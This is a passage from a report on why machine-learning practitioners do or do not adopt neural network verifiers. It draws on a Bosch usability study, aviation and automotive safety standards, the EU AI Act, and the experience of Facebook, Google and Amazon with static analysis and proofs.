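Some of the improvement was almost guaranteed, because the explanation included the names of the faulty components and specifications. The number of correct fixes is more informative, since the explanation did not suggest a fix. The paper gives only totals, so it is unclear how many individuals improved. At best, the four who succeeded the first time succeeded again and five others joined them. If the explanation had no effect and each of those five was equally likely to get better or worse, all five would improve about one time in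 32. That is encouraging, but it assumes the most favourable case, and the group was very small.

The study's design could have made the explanation look more or less helpful than it was. There was no control group, so the engineers may have done better the second time because they had practised, and they knew that colleagues at Bosch had developed the explanation program. But the second system was harder, with seven of the 13 engineers calling it difficult, compared with two for the airbag. The researchers had also highlighted the faulty specifications in the raw output, which a model checker does not do. On balance, the explanation probably helped these engineers understand and correct the conflicts.

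It is less clear that a similar explanation would help someone who uses a neural network verifier. The counterexample is usually a single input, such as an altered picture, which the user can look at and run through the network. The difficulty is fixing the problem it reveals. A Bosch engineer could rewrite the requirement that caused the conflict, but a network has no such line to correct, so the practitioner would normally have to retrain it. An "unknown" result or an unexplained error needs more interpretation, but the Bosch experiment included neither.

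### Would they use it?

In the survey of Bosch engineers, 34 of the 41 thought formal methods were at least probably usable in real development work. 38 answered "probably" or better when asked whether they could imagine using formal methods if the notation were easier to understand. But the survey reached people through internal mailing lists and personal recommendations, and those with no interest in the subject may not have replied.

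Support fell as the questions came closer to the engineers' own work. After the experiment, ten of the 13 thought the explanation program was at least probably usable in real development, and nine would consider using formal methods with it in real projects. Only four would consider using it in their own project, while five leaned against it and four had no opinion. The main reason for reluctance was that their current tools and processes did not fit well with formal methods or the program. Kaleeswaran and colleagues point out that Bosch projects use many different tools, so fitting the program into each would take a lot of work.

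The explanation therefore dealt with one obstacle but left another, and the same is probably true for machine-learning teams. Practitioners who fully understand a verifier's result still have to fit the verifier into the scripts that train, test and release a model, and a tutorial doesn't remove that work.

Some of the engineers doubted that notation was the main problem. One wrote that the hard part was specifying a formal model, and that "if you can manage that, you can also manage the notation". People who write specifications for neural networks have had the same experience, which suggests that courses should spend more time on how to choose a property. The exercises that come with the tools often start from ACAS Xu, for which engineers wrote the properties years ago, so a learner can complete them without deciding what a network should do. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS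 Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, for example, is step six of a long worked series on those networks.

Another systems engineer at Bosch thought that wider acceptance depended on being able to "keep the formal stuff away from the users". The engineer said that Astrée and Polyspace find more defects in code than QA-C, but many projects use QA-C because people with no knowledge of formal methods can run it easily. This is one person's account, but it concerns what projects use, whereas the survey mostly recorded opinions. It suggests that hiding the formal part of a verifier might gain more users than teaching it.

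Kaleeswaran and colleagues did not report whether the four willing engineers went on to use the program, and the Heriot-Watt paper was written before most of its students could have started work. A teacher could find out with little effort by writing to former students a year after a course and asking whether they had run a verifier on a model at work and, if so, whether they had done it more than once.

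## Do safety standards and regulation create demand?

Engineers who know how to run a verifier still need a reason to use it at work, and safety standards or regulation could provide one. A regulator could require a proof before a product goes on sale, or accept a proof in place of tests the team would otherwise have to run. A standard could also describe the method, which would give engineers a recognised document to cite when a manager or an inspector objects.

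All of these affect the earlier calculation, in which a proof is worth buying if its cost C is less than p × L, the chance that it prevents a failure multiplied by the loss. A compulsory proof makes L very large, because L then includes the lost sales. If a proof replaces tests that would have cost T, the condition becomes

C − T < p × L.

A recognised description of the method lowers C, because the team spends less time persuading other people.

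None of the main documents on neural networks requires a proof. But aviation authorities have accepted proofs about ordinary software for many years, and their experience is the best available guide to how acceptance can affect demand.

### The precedent of DO-333

Developers of civil aircraft software work to a standard called DO-178C, which lists objectives they must meet, mostly through reviews and tests. RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), known as DO-333, sets out how those objectives change when a developer uses formal methods. Under the supplement, a developer can earn certification credit for a proof, which means the authority counts it towards an objective that tests would otherwise have to meet. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recognises the supplement, under its European name ED-216, in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance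 Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*.

Airbus was using formal tools long before DO-333 existed. Souyris, Wiels and colleagues date the start of this work to 2001 in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*. According to Military Embedded Systems, Airbus used a program called Caveat in 2002 to prove detailed requirements on software for the A380 airliner instead of testing its functions one at a time. DO-333 describes this example.

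The older standard, DO-178B, already mentioned formal methods as an "alternative method", but HCSS's *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), a set of conference slides, reports that it was still hard to persuade the authorities to give credit for the A380 proofs. The slides also quote a commenter who did not want to recommend formal methods but needed guidance on how to deal with them if a project used them.

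Airbus adopted formal tools for its own reasons, and its engineers then helped to write the standard. Hervé Delseny of Airbus and Virginie Wiels of ONERA, the French aerospace research centre, helped write the account of Airbus's experience. With Brown and one other colleague, they also wrote a paper on the subgroup that drafted the supplement.

The standard may still have helped other companies to follow. NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* says it greatly improved the prospects for formal methods in certification, but adds that developers would need more guidance. NASA therefore commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins in 2012 to produce worked examples. *Testing or Formal Verification*, by Moy, Ledinot and colleagues, reports that replacing tests with proofs was worthwhile for both Airbus and Dassault-Aviation because it made maintenance easier and saved time on repeated work. Its authors include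 employees of both companies and of firms that sell formal verification tools, so they had reasons to be positive.

Collins Aerospace's *Case Introduction* (2019) gives lower cost, rather than certification credit, as "the real reason" to use formal methods. On whether they satisfy certification objectives, it says "Maybe (see DO-333)". Formal tools can lower costs by automating tedious reviews and finding defects before they become expensive to fix.

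These accounts don't count the projects that have claimed credit under DO-333, so the size of its effect is unknown. It probably made formal methods cheaper for companies that already wanted to use them, but there is little sign that it created that demand. The accounts also concern software engineers in a regulated industry who start from written requirements, which most machine-learning practitioners do not have.

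### Why a network needs different rules

DO-178C does not transfer well to a trained network. Under this standard, developers check that tests exercise every part of the program and that each part of the code traces back to a requirement. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, explains why neither check works for a network. A few tests can exercise all of its code, since the same multiplications run for every input, and no single weight traces back to a particular requirement.

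That leaves open whether training has introduced unintended behaviour, a question a verifier can partly answer. Cofer, who worked at Collins Aerospace, gives the example of a Boeing network that plans how one aircraft should avoid another. He and two colleagues used the verifier Marabou to confirm that the aircraft always turns away when the two are flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart. They also found that it does not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at a certain minimum distance, which the designers had not intended.

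### EASA's concept paper

EASA published a concept paper, its first guidance on machine learning, in December 2021 and a second issue in March 2024. The paper introduces "learning assurance", a set of checks on the data, the training and the finished model. Among other things, an applicant has to show that both the trained model and the version running on the aircraft's hardware are stable.

EASA uses "stability" to mean that small changes to ordinary inputs do not cause large changes in the output, which is close to what this report calls local robustness. It reserves "robustness" for behaviour under abnormal or hostile conditions. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC use "robustness" for both, according to MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024). A practitioner who reads both sets of documents could easily try to prove the wrong property.

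The concept paper is guidance, not law. EASA has a rulemaking task, RMT.0742, to turn it into rules. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, September 2026) reported that the agency was moving towards requirements for particular domains. A company that wants to certify a network in Europe can therefore see what kind of evidence EASA expects, but there is no settled list of accepted methods yet.

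### The ForMuLA study

The most detailed official look at verifiers in aviation is ForMuLA (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance), a joint project of EASA and Collins Aerospace that published its report in April 2023. Its case study was a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* notes that ground crews would use the estimate to plan maintenance, so a wrong estimate would not directly affect an aircraft in flight.

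Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, describe the technical work on an estimator of this kind. It is a convolutional network that reads a series of measurements taken over time. They turned two requirements into mathematics:

- Stability: a small change to the readings may change the estimated life by only a small amount.
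- Monotonicity: when the readings shift steadily in one direction, the estimate must move in the direction that engineers expect.

Both requirements should hold for every series of readings. That was too much to check, so the researchers checked only the neighbourhood of each point in their test data. They wrote these local properties as linear constraints and gave them to an existing network verifier. To settle more cases, they combined abstract interpretation, the general theory behind bound propagation, with simulations that search for a counterexample.

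Kirov and colleagues analysed the estimator's stability in neighbourhoods of test points rather than over every input, which leaves gaps between the neighbourhoods. They leave it to future work to calculate how good this approximation is. Their proofs therefore apply only within those neighbourhoods, and an engineer would need a further argument to conclude that the estimator is stable everywhere.

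Kirov and Rollini released their models and properties as a public benchmark, described in *Benchmark* (Kirov and Rollini, 2024). Ladner and colleagues report that in the competition's version of the benchmark, the stability properties let between 2 and 16 inputs change by 5% to 40%, and the monotonicity properties shift the readings by 5% to 20%. These changes are much larger than the few per cent typical of image benchmarks, but they affect far fewer inputs.

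EASA concluded that formal methods can help to show stability, robustness and intended behaviour for several of its objectives, but that the tools would have to handle larger networks. The tools have improved since then, though networks that process camera images are still much harder to verify.

ForMuLA's effect on demand depends on what EASA does with it. In its announcement, EASA lists among the project's results a subset of formal methods that could serve as "efficient means of compliance", wording that an engineer can cite. But the report recommends no specific method or tool. Collins also had commercial reasons to take part. Cofer's slides include "positioning Collins as a tech leader in the area" in one of the project's goals.

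### Proofs beside statistics

EASA commissioned a larger project, MLEAP, from Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and Numalis, a company that sells a verifier. Over two years, the consortium worked on three applications: transcribing air traffic control speech, spotting damage in pictures of aircraft, and the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. Its final report of May 2024 rates how well different methods suit different properties:

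| What the team has to show | Field trials and expert judgement | Statistical methods | Formal methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training algorithm is stable | Unsuitable | Suitable | Unsuitable |
| The trained model is stable | Possible, with limited confidence | Suitable | Suitable |
| The model copes with rare, difficult cases | Only for specific catastrophic scenarios | Suitable | Possible, combined with statistics |
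| Which states the system can reach | Unsuitable | Unsuitable | Suitable |

The consortium labels these ratings "a priori", so they are expert judgements rather than experimental results. They suggest that an applicant who has to show that a model is stable could use either a verifier or statistics on a well-chosen set of samples. Reachability, such as showing that an aircraft can never enter a dangerous state, is the only case in which the ratings leave no alternative to formal methods.

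The MLEAP Consortium also notes that most formal tools are still academic and that a verifier can usually prove only local properties. It recommends combining methods. EASA (2024) expects the findings to support its rulemaking and its work on the industry's own standard.

### ED-324, still a draft

That standard is ED-324, which the American body SAE will publish as ARP6983. A joint committee of SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE, created in 2019, is writing it for developing machine learning for aircraft and air traffic control. It could affect demand for verifiers more than any other document, because manufacturers would normally follow it when they apply for approval.

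The committee has moved its dates back. In August 2025, SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target. The committee was still working through about 1,800 comments from the first SAE ballot, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) had just invited more. As of December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A companion document of worked use cases, once planned for the second quarter of 2026, is now due on 30 June 2027, so engineers may have the standard for six months before they have the examples.

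Cofer's 2023 outline of the process shows where a verifier would fit. The developer first defines the conditions in which the system must work, then collects data that represent them and trains the model. The developer then verifies the trained model by showing that it handles new inputs, is stable under small changes and behaves acceptably near the edge of its intended conditions. Finally, the developer must show that the program on the aircraft keeps the properties of the trained model. A proof about an ONNX file would help verify the trained model but would not settle the last step, because the program on the aircraft can differ from the file in rounding and other ways.

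Cofer also suggested that a company could use formal methods, ordinary mathematical reasoning or extremely dense test data to justify the claim that a simple network has no unintended behaviour. By "simple" he meant a network with a few sensor inputs whose ranges are known, and he expected complex networks to fail the objectives for now. One of the eight entries in his list of useful techniques names the verification tools α,β-CROWN, NNV, Marabou and VeriNet. Another is run-time assurance, in which a conventional system monitors the network and takes over if it misbehaves. A company with a reliable backup of this kind has less need to prove anything about the network.

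The draft's scope further limits the demand for proofs. Aviation sorts software into five levels by the effect of a failure, from A (catastrophic) to E (none). According to the committee's slides, the first edition covers only supervised models that do not change after training, and only up to level C. It therefore excludes functions at levels A and B, where failures do the most harm and a proof would be easiest to justify. The slides also describe the approach as performance-based, with thresholds and accepted errors, which suits testing at least as well as proof.

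### A standard about proofs

ISO/IEC 24029-2, published on 1 August 2023, deals directly with formal methods for neural networks. ISO/IEC (2023) describe it as a methodology to "select, apply and manage formal methods to prove robustness properties". It was the current edition in the latest catalogue listings.

A safety standard gives engineers a method to cite but does not oblige anyone to use it. A company can choose to follow the standard, a customer can write it into a contract, or a law can refer to it. Otherwise, a team that ignores it faces no penalty.

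The ISO/IEC standard also costs money to read. One reseller lists the 23-page document at US$193. That price would be trivial for an aircraft manufacturer, but a data scientist who is only curious about verification will probably read a free tutorial instead. Cost could matter more for small companies, which may need several related standards to understand one.

### Road vehicles

For cars, the main document is ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and artificial intelligence, which ISO published in December 2024. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is provisional. After three years, ISO can extend it once, turn it into a full standard or withdraw it. ISO/PAS 8800 addresses dangerous vehicle behaviour caused by wrong outputs, design errors or hardware faults in the vehicle's AI components. It builds on two older standards, ISO 26262 for faults in electronic systems and ISO 21448 for systems that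 work as designed but not well enough.

A manufacturer that follows ISO/PAS 8800 has to argue, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable, and a proof could be part of that evidence. But for a network that detects pedestrians, a proof of local robustness would cover small changes to known images and leave out most of what worries a car maker, such as unfamiliar clothing or a dirty camera. Proofs are better suited to small networks that control speed or braking, where an engineer can state limits on the output.

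### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act could affect far more machine-learning practitioners than any aviation standard, because its high-risk uses include credit scoring and recruitment, which ordinary data-science teams work on. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also requires measures against adversarial examples where appropriate, so a local robustness proof would be relevant evidence.

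Article 15 does not mention proofs, and a provider can comply in several other ways. It allows providers to make systems robust through redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans. A lender might test its model with altered applications, restrict who can send queries and refer doubtful cases to a person. Nothing in the text suggests that these measures would be less acceptable than a verifier's result. Article 15 also does not apply directly to aircraft and cars, because the Act leaves those to their own safety laws.

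The details are meant to come from harmonised standards. Once the European Commission has cited such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the duties it covers. CEN and CENELEC, the standards bodies the Commission asked to produce the standards, missed the April 2025 deadline. Most high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the standards were not ready. Under the proposal, they would apply no later than December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A company planning for Article 15 will need to check which dates now apply and which standards the Commission has cited.

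A sales presentation by Numalis shows one way this law could lead companies to use a verifier. It describes a European "Trustworthiness Framework" that would set robustness requirements and refer to the ISO/IEC 24029 series for how to assess them. If the final text kept that reference, many companies would first encounter formal methods through a compliance checklist. But the presentation shows both statistical and formal methods leading to the audit report, so even a company that sells formal methods does not present them as the only way to comply.

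### Qualifying the verifier

A company that chooses a proof may have to show that its verifier works. In aviation this is called tool qualification, and it applies when a developer relies on a tool's output without checking it by other means. EASA recognises a separate document for this, DO-330 (ED-215 in Europe).

DO-330 has five levels of rigour, the strictest of which are for tools that could insert an error into the aircraft's software. A verifier can only fail to detect an error, so it would normally fall into one of the two least strict levels. Even then, the developer has to write down what the tool must do on the project, test the exact version in use against that description and control changes to the tool afterwards.

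Qualifying a research tool that changes several times a year would be difficult for any company. Qualification tests should catch faults like the bug that made α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT accept false properties of networks with average pooling, but only if the tester thinks to include overlapping pooling windows. A small, separate program that checks proof certificates could reduce the work, because the company could qualify the checker instead of the much larger verifier.

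A commercial vendor could do most of this work once and sell the evidence to many customers, as vendors of other aviation tools already do. A standard might then raise the use of verifiers by creating a market for qualified products, which might not include the winner of the yearly competition.

### Who writes the documents

The people who write these documents mostly work for manufacturers, regulators and a few specialist companies. The two chairs of EUROCAE's working group come from Airbus and Thales. Aircraft makers want a standard they can meet at reasonable cost with their existing methods, which may help explain why the drafts set objectives but don't prescribe methods.

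At least one verifier vendor, Numalis, has had an unusual amount of influence on standards and regulation for a company with about 23 staff. It describes itself as a major contributor to the ISO/IEC 24029 series, and slides from MLEAP call it an "ISO/IEC standard editor on AI robustness". It also helped write the MLEAP report, which EASA is drawing on for its rules. Numalis sells Saimple, a tool that it says ensures compliance with the ISO/IEC 24029 series.

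Vendors often help write technical standards, since few people outside the vendors and universities know the subject. Numalis has an interest in rules that favour proofs, which is a reason to treat its account of the AI Act with care. But the documents it has helped to write do not require proofs, and the MLEAP report rates statistical methods as equally suitable for showing that a model is stable.

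### Has a standard led anyone to adopt a verifier?

No published case describes a company that began using a network verifier regularly because a standard required it. The nearest examples are research projects that anticipate ED-324.

One comes from Airbus. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, presents checks on a surrogate model, a network that imitates a slower engineering calculation, and opens by linking them to ARP6983 and ForMuLA. Around each test point X, every input may change by up to 5%, and each output fᵢ must stay between a lower limit lᵢ(X) and an upper limit uᵢ(X). For an altered input Z, the largest breach of these limits is

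g(Z; X) = maxᵢ max(fᵢ(Z) − uᵢ(X), lᵢ(X) − fᵢ(Z)).

The model is locally stable at X if g is at most zero for every permitted Z. Ducoffe illustrates one case where this property holds and one where an altered input violates it. The context for this work was a draft standard, but these examples do not show that Airbus runs such checks on its products.

Collins Aerospace also cites the need for approval from aviation authorities as a motive for its benchmark. But it already had specialists on staff and was using formal methods on ordinary software to save money. The prospect of a standard may have directed the specialists' attention to neural networks without giving the company its ability to do the work.

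The Airbus Helicopters team behind the weight estimator used a proof only for the ranges of values inside the network. The engineers relied on statistics for stability, the property that EASA's guidance addresses.

Nobody can follow ED-324 until it is published, so it is too soon to count its lack of adopters against it. The lack of reported adopters counts slightly more against ISO/IEC 24029-2, which has been available for over three years. However, companies rarely publish how they test their products, and Numalis's customers in aeronautics and defence may be using Saimple under that standard without saying so.

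Regulators also have more and more alternatives to proof. *Bounding the Black Box*, a paper from April 2026, proposes a statistical form of certification for AI regulation. It argues that formal verification cannot handle networks of more than a few thousand neurons. That claim is out of date, since verifiers in the competition now prove some properties of networks with over 100 million parameters. The paper's stronger objection is that a verifier needs the network's weights, while an outside assessor may only be able to send the model inputs and read its answers.

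Airbus was persuaded to use proofs on ordinary software because a proof could replace tests it would have had to repeat after each change. That saving is also harder to obtain with a network. A team that retrains a network still has to measure its accuracy on test data, because a proof of stability does not show that the answers are right. The cost of the verifier therefore mostly adds to the cost of testing, and T, the amount a team saves by having a proof, is small.

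## What has led software engineers to adopt formal tools, and would it work for machine learning?

Facebook, Google and Amazon have made automated code analysis part of ordinary programmers' daily work, although, unlike Airbus, they had no aviation authority to satisfy. Their engineers have published figures on how programmers responded. These figures are the best evidence on uptake because they record what programmers did with a tool as well as what they thought of it. However, they cover source code rather than trained networks, and most of the tools at Facebook and Google look for bugs without proving that a program is correct.

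### What users and experts report

Brugger and colleagues interviewed 30 people about deductive verification and analysed 29 of the interviews, excluding one person who turned out to lack experience with it. Twenty-two said that the usefulness of verification depends on how critical the software is, and eight mentioned how many people use the code. Ten weighed cost against benefit, and one of them called verification "ridiculously expensive". Eleven said that it suits only software with well-defined requirements, which most image classifiers and language models lack.

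Brugger and colleagues draw four conditions for success from these interviews: concentrating on the most critical components, starting early, having mature tools and fitting into the way a team already works. They also name five barriers: verification often costs more than it brings in, specifications and annotations take a lot of work, users need special expertise, automation takes control away from users, and proofs need maintenance as the code changes. Starting early makes the last barrier worse, because early code is still changing and changes break proofs, so many interviewees preferred to verify code that was more or less finished.

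Twelve interviewees brought up proof maintenance. Eight complained that proofs are unstable, so that a small change to one definition can break proofs elsewhere. Interviewees also complained about a lack of control over automated verifiers, which pass much of the work to a solver. When the solver fails, the user often can't tell whether the program is wrong, the annotations are too weak or the problem lies in the solver itself. Nine interviewees described such tools as black boxes. Sixteen worried about speed. One got annoyed after ten seconds, and another found it unbearable to wait more than 30 seconds for useful feedback.

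Two larger surveys cover formal methods in general. *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (Gleirscher and Marmsoler, 2020) is based on 216 responses to an online questionnaire, collected between August 2017 and March 2019. *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020) is based on replies from 130 of the 170 prominent experts invited. They could choose up to 12 limits on industrial adoption from a list of 18. The table lists the main obstacles alongside those from the interviews.

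| Obstacle | Interviews (29 analysed) | Questionnaire (216 responses) | Expert survey (130 responses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise and training | 19 interviewees | Second toughest | 71.5% |
| Immature or poorly maintained tools | 13 interviewees | Moderate to tough | 66.9% |
| Poor fit with existing processes | No single count | Added by respondents, so unranked | 66.9% |
| Large systems or slow tools | 16 interviewees (speed) | Toughest (large systems) | 17.7% (too slow for release schedules) |
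| Cost | 10 interviewees | Added by respondents, so unranked | 26.9% |
| Maintaining proofs | 12 interviewees | Least difficult | Not on the list |

The studies disagree most about proof maintenance, probably because the questionnaire covered many methods, while Brugger and colleagues interviewed only people who do deductive verification, where a person has to write part of the proof. Gleirscher and Marmsoler found that users of theorem proving often rated maintenance as tough, while users of model checking seldom did, possibly because model checking is more automatic. Network verifiers also work automatically, so their users' experience should be closer to that of model-checking users.

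All three samples lean towards people who believe in the methods. Of the 30 people Brugger and colleagues interviewed, 14 were students, 13 were senior researchers and three were developers or proof engineers, though 27 of the interviews covered industrial projects. Gleirscher and Marmsoler advertised their survey partly in online groups on safety standards, and 180 of their 216 respondents had already applied formal methods in some field. Regulators were a minor motive for these respondents, well behind private interest. The experts in the third survey mostly blamed a lack of training, and only 13.1% chose the answer that other approaches to software quality work better. People who have spent their careers on a method may be more likely to blame a lack of training than to doubt the method's benefits.

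None of the surveys focused on programmers who had considered formal tools and rejected them. The closest group is the respondents to Gleirscher and Marmsoler's survey who intended to use formal methods less in future, and their top complaint was poor tools.

### Facebook changes the moment of the warning

Facebook's Infer is a static analyser, a tool that examines source code without running it. It looks for errors such as crashes and memory leaks in mobile apps and server code. Infer grew out of academic research on separation logic, a way of reasoning about how programs use memory, and Facebook bought the start-up behind it in 2013.

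*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* describes what happened when the Infer team deployed the tool in two ways. At first, Infer ran every night on all the code of Facebook's Android app. The team reviewed the results by hand and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the programmers who seemed best able to fix them. The programmers acted on almost none of these issues, although the team believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false alarms.

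The team then ran the same analysis each time a programmer submitted a change for review, and the findings appeared as comments alongside those of human reviewers. Programmers fixed over 70% of the reported issues. When Facebook released Infer's code to the public, it put the rate at around 80%. The nightly trial was small, but chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. If each of 20 issues had had a 70% chance of being fixed, the probability of four or fewer fixes would have been below one in 100,000.

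Facebook's programmers explained that a report about old code interrupts their work, and they need time to get back into a problem they have forgotten. During code review, they are already thinking about the code. They also said that a report on a new change is likely to reach someone who knows the code, while the person who introduced an old error may have left the company.

Other things changed along with the timing. Infer now reported only problems that the code change had introduced, and its reports reached the author within about 15 to 20 minutes, without anyone having to assign them. The bugs were also different. An error in old code has already survived testing and perhaps years of use, so it may never cause trouble. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* provides some evidence of this. Google's programmers considered 74% of the issues they saw while compiling new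 code to be real problems, compared with 21% of those in code already in the shared codebase. Part of Infer's improvement may therefore come from reporting bugs that were more worth fixing.

Infer's developers also gave up a proof to gain users. In 2016 they began work on a tool to prove that Java programs contain no data races, errors in which two parts of a program use the same memory at once and at least one of them changes it. Ten months later, a group of Android engineers who were about to let hundreds of classes run in parallel asked for help. They couldn't wait another year for the tool's planned launch. The team stopped trying to prove that no races remained and built a faster bug-finder whose reports the engineers could act on, and this was enough for them.

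### Google fails at code review, then succeeds

Moving warnings to code review is not enough on its own, because Google tried it before Facebook did and gave up. Its tool, FindBugs, recognised patterns in Java programs that tend to cause errors. In 2006 a small team began running it every night and showing the results on a web page, which few programmers visited. The team then sorted the warnings by hand and filed bug reports. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week on the backlog. They reviewed 3,954 warnings and filed reports on 1,746 of them, but fixed only 640, or 16% of those reviewed.

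In its last attempt, the team showed FindBugs warnings during code review. Google dropped this in 2011, when it replaced its review software. Programmers had lost confidence in the tool because of its false alarms. Two people could also see different warnings for the same code because of their personal settings, and the system sometimes presented old problems as new ones.

Its successor, Tricorder, allows a check in code review only if any engineer can understand its warnings, the warnings include guidance on a fix, and programmers find at least 90% of them useful. Google counts a warning as an "effective false positive" if the programmer took no positive action after seeing it, even when the bug was real. Programmers can click "Not useful" on any warning. If an analyser gets too many of these clicks, the Tricorder team switches it off until its author improves it. In January 2018, Tricorder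 analysed about 50,000 changes a day. Reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day, and programmers clicked "Not useful" about 250 times a day.

For its most reliable checks, Google made the compiler reject the faulty code. Before switching on such a check, the team repaired every existing instance of the fault in the codebase and asked the affected programmers to approve the repairs. In a survey of programmers who had received a repair, 57% were happy to have it, 41% were neutral and 2% objected.

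Clearer wording helped at Google, as it had in the experiment at Bosch. One check warned programmers when they misused a text-formatting function. The warnings were always correct, but about once a week a programmer reported one as wrong because they thought the function accepted more kinds of placeholder than it did. The complaints stopped after the team added to the message that only one kind works.

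Google's checks are mostly simple. In 2018 Google did not use methods like Infer's on a large scale, and FindBugs remained only as a command-line tool with few users. Google's figures therefore show how programmers treat automatic warnings in general, and would apply to a verifier only to the extent that its results resemble those warnings.

### Amazon treats proofs as tests

Programmers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, have adopted formal proofs. In *Code-Level Model Checking in the Software Development Workflow*, Chong, Cook and colleagues (2020) describe how they verified a library of basic C functions that much other AWS software depends on. They used CBMC, which turns a C program into a logical formula that has a solution exactly when the program can break one of its stated conditions. If the formula has no solution, that proves the program cannot break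 any of them. The main property they checked was memory safety, which includes never reading or writing outside the memory the program has reserved.

One full-time verification engineer and two interns covered 171 entry points, the functions that other programs can call, in 24 weeks. That is at most 72 person-weeks, or about two working days per function. They found 83 issues and rated two as severe and 50 as minor. The library's developers accepted fixes for all 83, with a median time of five days.

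The verification team had made four changes to how it worked. It wrote specifications as ordinary C conditions inside the code, so the developers' usual tests would check them too. It laid out each proof like a unit test, a short program that tests one function. It stored the proofs with the code and used continuous integration to rerun them on every proposed change, and each result appeared as a tick or a cross beside the other tests. It also sent the developers code that fixed each bug instead of a bug report.

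Chong and colleagues credit all four, and nobody has separated their effects. The repairs alone could explain why the developers fixed everything, since they only had to review and accept them. The repairs are less likely to explain why the developers went on to write 89 contracts of their own by the time the project reached its target. Contracts are specifications of what must hold before and after a function runs. The specialists still wrote the proofs.

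In other teams at AWS, developers write the proofs as well. Tuttle reports in *Model Checking Memory Safety of Industrial Code* that more than 20 developers in three teams had written over 800 memory-safety proofs across more than 18 projects. Continuous integration checked as many as 6,000 proofs a day. Twenty is a small number for Amazon, but these developers write proofs as part of their normal job, and neither Facebook nor Google reports developers doing that.

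Checking for memory safety made this easier, because the developers did not first have to define correct behavior. CBMC can generate the conditions for memory safety automatically, and writing outside reserved memory is a mistake in almost any program.

Amazon also changed its language for describing designs. Some of its engineers had used TLA+, which looks more like mathematics than programming, but many others struggled to learn it. According to *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services*, the company has been developing P since 2019. In P, an engineer describes a system as a set of machines that send one another messages. Amazon's programmers already think about their services this way. Teams behind its main storage, database and computing products have used P. The article gives no count of users, and it still lists a steep learning curve and academic-style tools among the main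 barriers to formal methods in industry.

### Removing the specification

Amazon reached far more people when it stopped asking them for a specification. Its cloud customers control access to their data with policies, which are lists of rules that allow or deny requests. The rules can interact in confusing ways, as when one admits everyone at a partner company and another blocks a certain network except for requests from a different company. Amazon built a tool called Zelkova that translates a policy into a formula and gives it to SMT solvers. At first, Zelkova checked whether a policy met a written specification of acceptable access, and few customers would have written one.

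Amazon's engineers then built Access Analyzer, a service that uses Zelkova to work out who outside a customer's account can reach each resource. It lists them in the terms the customer already uses for policies, and the customer only has to decide whether each kind of access is intended. Customers can turn the service on with one click, and it repeats the analysis whenever a policy changes.

In five years, the number of daily solver queries behind such features grew from about a thousand to a billion. University of Washington's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* gives about the same figure for a single solver, cvc5, which Amazon also uses in several other products. These figures count queries rather than customers, and one customer's click may cause thousands of queries. This is still regular use of a formal method in real projects, although the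 customers may not know it.

Amazon's feature for blocking public access to stored data treats the data as public if a solver gives no answer within the time limit. This is safe, but it can lock legitimate users out of their own data. When Amazon's engineers tested a new version of a solver, it timed out on some queries that the old version had answered, so they kept both versions running.

### Retraining is not like editing code

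Facebook's method relies on most of a program staying the same when a programmer edits it. Its analysis tool, Infer, checks the change in about 15 minutes, whereas a run over a whole app can take more than an hour. Retraining a network usually changes every weight, so a verifier has to redo every proof from the beginning.

The computer does most of the extra work, though, since the team has no written proof to repair. The team mostly has to pay for computing time and check that nobody has changed the input scaling without updating the property.

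The computing time is often bearable. A check on 100 pictures with a short time limit can finish within about two hours. That is far too slow for feedback during code review, but someone who has waited all day for a network to train can probably wait two more hours. A team that trains dozens of versions to compare settings could verify only the one it plans to release.

### What to do about a failed property

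When Infer reports a problem, the programmer can usually fix it by editing a few lines of code, but a neural network has no such lines to edit. The team can add similar examples to the training data and retrain, but this doesn't guarantee that the property will hold. They can also use certified training and accept lower accuracy, or settle for a weaker property.

Sometimes the best fix is outside the network. If a cruise-control network must never request an acceleration above a certain limit, one line of ordinary code can cap its requests at that limit. The limit then holds whatever the network does, so the team no longer needs a verifier for that property. Proofs are more useful for requirements that a simple cap can't enforce, such as requiring an estimate to move in the right direction when a reading rises.

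Google's experience suggests how practitioners would react to failures they can't easily repair. On ordinary colour-image classifiers, most of a verifier's definite answers are counterexamples. A practitioner who saw them after every retraining, but wouldn't give up accuracy to fix them, would soon ignore them. Because the practitioner wouldn't act on them, nearly all of these correct results would be effective false positives by Google's definition, and the Tricorder team would switch the check off.

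For a similar reason, Amazon's success with memory safety doesn't carry over to local robustness. Both properties are easy to generate automatically, but programmers agree that a memory error is a bug, whereas a classifier can be useful without being robust at a given radius, and someone has to choose that radius. A check is more likely to hold practitioners' attention if the network normally passes it, because a failure is then unexpected. This again favours small networks used for control or to estimate wear, rather than image classifiers.

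### A check after each retraining

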